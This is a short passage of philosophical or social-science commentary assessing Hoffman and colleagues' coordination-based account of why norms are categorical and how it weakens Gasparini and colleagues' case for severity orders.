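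The evidence for the model is also limited. Hoffman and colleagues apply it to human rights, revolutions and territorial disputes. These illustrations fit the theory, but other explanations may fit them too. Hoffman and colleagues accept that norms are categorical partly because categories are easier to notice and communicate. They argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because categorical norms persist even when the stakes are high and governments deliberate carefully.

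Gasparini and colleagues argue for severity orders partly by citing felonies and security classifications as signs that violations differ in kind. If Hoffman and colleagues are right, this argument is weaker. People may have learned to think in categories because groups can enforce them, even where a threshold would prevent more harm. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that such habits can carry over into situations where nobody needs to coordinate.
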